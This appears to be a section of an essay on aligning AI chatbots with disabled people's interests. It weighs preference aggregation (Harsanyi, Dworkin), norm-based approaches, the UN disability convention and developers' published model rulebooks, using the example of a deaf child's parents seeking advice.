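Utilitarian philosophers and economists had to decide which preferences should count long before anyone trained a chatbot. The economist John Harsanyi gave priority to a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a calm enough state to choose well. He also proved a theorem that, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, AI researchers use as an argument for combining preferences. If every person and the AI system make choices that meet certain standards of consistency, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

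U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how good outcome x is by the first person's own preferences, and w₁ is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should treat each possibility as equally likely. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, but hearing raters and deaf signers do not.

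Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. On that reading, the child's term in the sum depends on how well the child's life goes by the child's own preferences, not on a hearing rater's opinion of it. That opinion hardly belongs in the rater's own term either, because a stranger's choice of language makes almost no difference to the rater's welfare.

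Replacing raters' actual preferences with informed ones would remove some mistakes. A developer could show raters what people with spinal injuries report about their lives, then ask them to judge the replies again. This would help less with goods that are hard to describe, such as sharing a sign language. The baby's case is harder still, because two conflicting preferences could both be fully informed. A child who grows up signing may come to treasure it, while the same child, brought up only with speech, might be glad of that instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because some experiences change what a person values without correcting any mistake.

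Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or malice. That would change little here, because few raters wish deaf people any harm. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead proposed excluding external preferences, which are about what other people should have, and counting only personal preferences, which are about what one enjoys or has oneself. He argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. If a health service gives a disabled man less because his neighbours think he should have less, his share depends on their opinion of him as well as on what he and they need. Schneider gives a similar reason for ignoring a wish that others die sooner.

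A hearing rater's choice between replies about a deaf child is almost entirely an external preference, so Dworkin's rule would exclude it. But the rule would also exclude the preferences of deaf signers, because an adult who wants the child to grow up signing is expressing a preference about somebody else's life, even if she understands that life well. Dworkin's distinction therefore gives no group of raters the right to decide, and the signers' claim to be heard rests on what they know.

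### Evidence, a vote, or neither

Whether the majority's view of disabled lives should count depends on the question. If the question is how well deaf people's lives go, the majority's opinion is only weak evidence. Healthy people's predictions about life on dialysis, for example, were far too gloomy. A developer who has patients' own reports gains very little by adding strangers' guesses. An outsider's opinion is worth more when the outsider knows the person well and the person cannot answer.

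Hearing people are entitled to a vote on how much a government spends on teaching sign language. But they are not casting that vote when they choose between two paragraphs, just as people who answer a time trade-off question are not voting on other people's treatment.

The majority's view should not count at all in deciding whether a deaf child's interests matter as much as a hearing child's. Even if widespread moral beliefs are some evidence of what is right, a belief that others matter less is poor evidence when its holders stand to gain from it. Barnes's historical examples also show how badly majorities have judged people unlike themselves.

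A rater's choice of reply combines these three kinds of judgement. A developer could separate them by asking raters what they predict deaf people report, what they would choose for themselves, and what they think society owes a deaf child. It could then check the predictions against surveys and keep the other answers out of the model's estimates of wellbeing.

### Objections to giving disabled raters more weight

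Disabled people disagree among themselves. DisaBench's annotators agreed about pity and glorification barely more often than chance, and deaf adults do not all want deaf children to sign. Disagreement among people who know a subject is still useful, and a model can report it. People also give reasons in conversation that ratings leave out. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people discussed disability with a chatbot and judged its replies. Participants then suggested further characteristics to look for, which picked up subtler harms that the researchers' original list would have missed.

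Some disabled people cannot act as raters in the usual way. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how they give feedback, so a deaf rater might answer in a sign language and someone who finds text difficult might answer aloud. They also suggest dedicated representatives for people whose preferences are hard to obtain, such as small children. Representatives can misjudge a life too, as the proxies in the Down syndrome studies may have done. A representative for someone with a profound intellectual disability should at least have spent time with that person, and should describe what the person seems to enjoy instead of giving a single score.

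Group-based methods also require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Disability is sensitive medical information, and a rater may fear losing work by disclosing it. Removing names may do little to protect a rater's identity if only one rater in a city is both deaf and blind. A developer could make disclosure voluntary and recruit through disability organisations that keep the names to themselves. It could also infer groups from patterns in raters' choices without asking anyone about disability, as MaxMin-RLHF does. With only a handful of signers among thousands of raters, however, this method might easily miss them and group raters by an unrelated trait, such as a preference for long replies.

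The most serious objection is that a rule protecting every dissatisfied minority would also protect people who want a chatbot to insult disabled people. A developer can answer that a minority deserves extra weight only because of what its members know or stand to lose. Deaf adults know what signing adds to a life, while people who enjoy insults lose little by going without them. This answer is correct, but it requires a standard for deciding which preferences deserve protection. Collecting more preferences cannot supply that standard, because the developer would still have to decide which of those to count.

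### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should aim directly at standards of conduct and treat ratings only as data about those standards. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those more basic values and reasons. Raters also seldom report what they want for themselves. Developers ask them whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are already applying a standard, however imperfectly.

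The right standard depends on the system's role. For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knew what the parents wanted. It would recognise that some choices are hard and give the parents what they need to choose well, without pretending that one option is best. It would respect their values and other people's. Respect for others matters most here because the other person is the parents' own child. An assistant that served only its users could help anxious parents do what they already intended without mentioning what the child might lose.

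A triage system would need different standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that AI in healthcare may have to follow the ethics of the profession it works in, which pooling everyone's preferences could obscure. A hospital might decide that expected quality of life must not affect who receives emergency treatment first. This rule could protect a paralysed patient even if the model still rated quality of life with paralysis as low. It cannot protect users who ask the model for advice, because the rating affects the answers they read.

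Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards and to receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. This test gives fairly clear results for the parents' question. Deaf adults could reasonably reject a standard that let chatbots present signing as evidence of failure, and hearing parents could reasonably reject one that hid what cochlear implants can do. A standard that required full information about both signing and implants would probably pass.

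If real agreement is out of reach, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms people would hypothetically agree to, or that groups could use different systems where those systems have little effect on anyone else. Neither suggestion helps the baby much. A hearing developer who imagines what deaf people would accept could easily repeat the outsider's mistake, and the parents' choice of chatbot could have a large effect on a child who did not choose it.

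### Equal worth and the UN convention

Negotiation is a poor way to settle whether disabled people matter equally, because a small group with little power could lose. This is a reason to fix some commitments in advance. The obvious source is the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006 and most countries have since ratified. It commits those countries to accept disabled people "as part of human diversity and humanity", protect their right to life on an equal basis with others, and prevent discriminatory denial of healthcare.

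The convention also requires governments to make it easier to learn sign language in education and to promote "the linguistic identity of the deaf community". Another article entitles disabled people to recognition and support for their cultural and linguistic identity, including deaf culture. A model that followed these articles could not treat signing only as a fallback. But it would not have to tell every family to sign, because the convention requires whichever languages and means of communication best suit each child.

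Disabled people must also take part in the decisions. The convention requires governments making policies that concern disabled people to consult and involve them, including disabled children, through the organisations that represent them. An AI company that copied this requirement would have to involve disabled people before it wrote its rules.

The convention binds governments, not companies, and the United States Senate failed to ratify it in 2012. A company could still adopt its principles. An article from the University of Oxford makes a similar case for human rights in general, arguing that building them into an AI system's constitution could protect individuals much more effectively in areas where people might blame the system for violations and escape responsibility themselves. However, the convention, like the Section 504 rule, can forbid someone to treat a disabled person's life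 as less worth saving without correcting their estimate of how good that life is.

### What developers' published rules say about disability

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids hateful content about protected groups and includes disability in its list of examples (OpenAI, 2025). The ban covers slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes". In one example, the model declines to put "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate but agrees to write "no parents". By the same reasoning, it should decline to write "no wheelchair users".

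This rule protects equal worth against open contempt, so it would not apply to reply A, which contains none. The Model Spec's newer guidance on users' mistaken beliefs may help the parents more. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Parents who write that signing will stop their son from talking are relying on such a premise, and a model that followed the guidance well would correct it.

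*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, relies more on general principles. It prohibits the model from facilitating illegal discrimination against users based on "protected characteristics". The passage does not list the characteristics, so which ones it covers depends on the law. The model must also treat users with basic dignity, even if the business that deploys it instructs it to demean them.

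Two of the constitution's other principles could help disabled people without mentioning them. Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and it should not be condescending about their ability to make their own decisions. A model that applied these principles well would not tell an autistic user to skip a date just because he is autistic. Claude should also give weight to the interests of people other than those it is helping, and the baby would be one of them. But a model that places little value on a signing community could follow all of these principles and still recommend reply A.

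### Who chooses and interprets the norms

Critics of norm-based training can object that somebody still has to write the norms, and that the writers may share the majority's assumptions. Li cites a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. The majority's assumptions can also affect how a model interprets the norms, because it learns what "dignity" or "flourishing" means from the same pretraining text and human feedback that the norms were supposed to correct.

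The best reply is that written norms are easier to challenge than a reward model. A deaf organisation can read a rule, propose a better one and test whether the model follows it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's explanation of its rulebook, calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In earlier pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules, though OpenAI said these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A general sample of that size would include hardly any deaf signers, so even a broader study would need to recruit disabled people deliberately.

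Researchers can automate some of the testing. *SpecEval* (2025) extracts statements from a developer's rulebook, generates prompts to test them and has AI models judge the answers. It focuses on whether a developer's model follows the developer's rules according to the developer's own judging model. This is a sensible minimum, but a model that would give reply A would probably also approve it as a judge. Deaf adults should judge a sample of the answers.

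Participation takes up disabled people's time. Li warns that it also puts the burden of explaining a group's values on the group, and that better-organised groups will be heard more. A national deaf association can comment on a draft rulebook, while people with severe chronic fatigue may struggle to attend a meeting. Developers could reduce the problem by paying contributors and accepting comments at any time and in any format. They could also look for conditions that no contributor has represented.

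### What each remedy can reach

No single remedy covers equal moral worth, wellbeing, particular goods and disabled people's say in development.

| Remedy | Equal worth | Wellbeing estimates | Particular goods | Say in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More disabled raters in one pool | No | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Juries who know the condition | No | Yes | Yes | As raters only |
| Separate reward models for each group | No | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | As raters only |
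| Maximising the worst-off group's reward | No | If that group is well informed | If the group that knows them counts separately | As raters only |
| Answers with several views | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Informed preferences | No | Yes | Only those a description can convey | No |
| Excluding preferences about others | Partly | No | No | No |
| Norms that those affected negotiate | Yes | If the norms require accuracy | If the norms mention them | Yes |
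| Fixed commitments like the UN convention | Yes | No | Some, including sign languages | Yes, if they require consultation |

Valuing disabled lives less and misjudging disabled people's wellbeing are problems that need almost entirely different remedies. An estimate of how satisfied a newly paralysed man will be in five years should come from surveys of people with similar injuries, including those who are unhappy. A developer could write a rule that when someone asks what life with a condition is like, the model should report what people with that condition say, how much their answers vary and how they tend to change over time.
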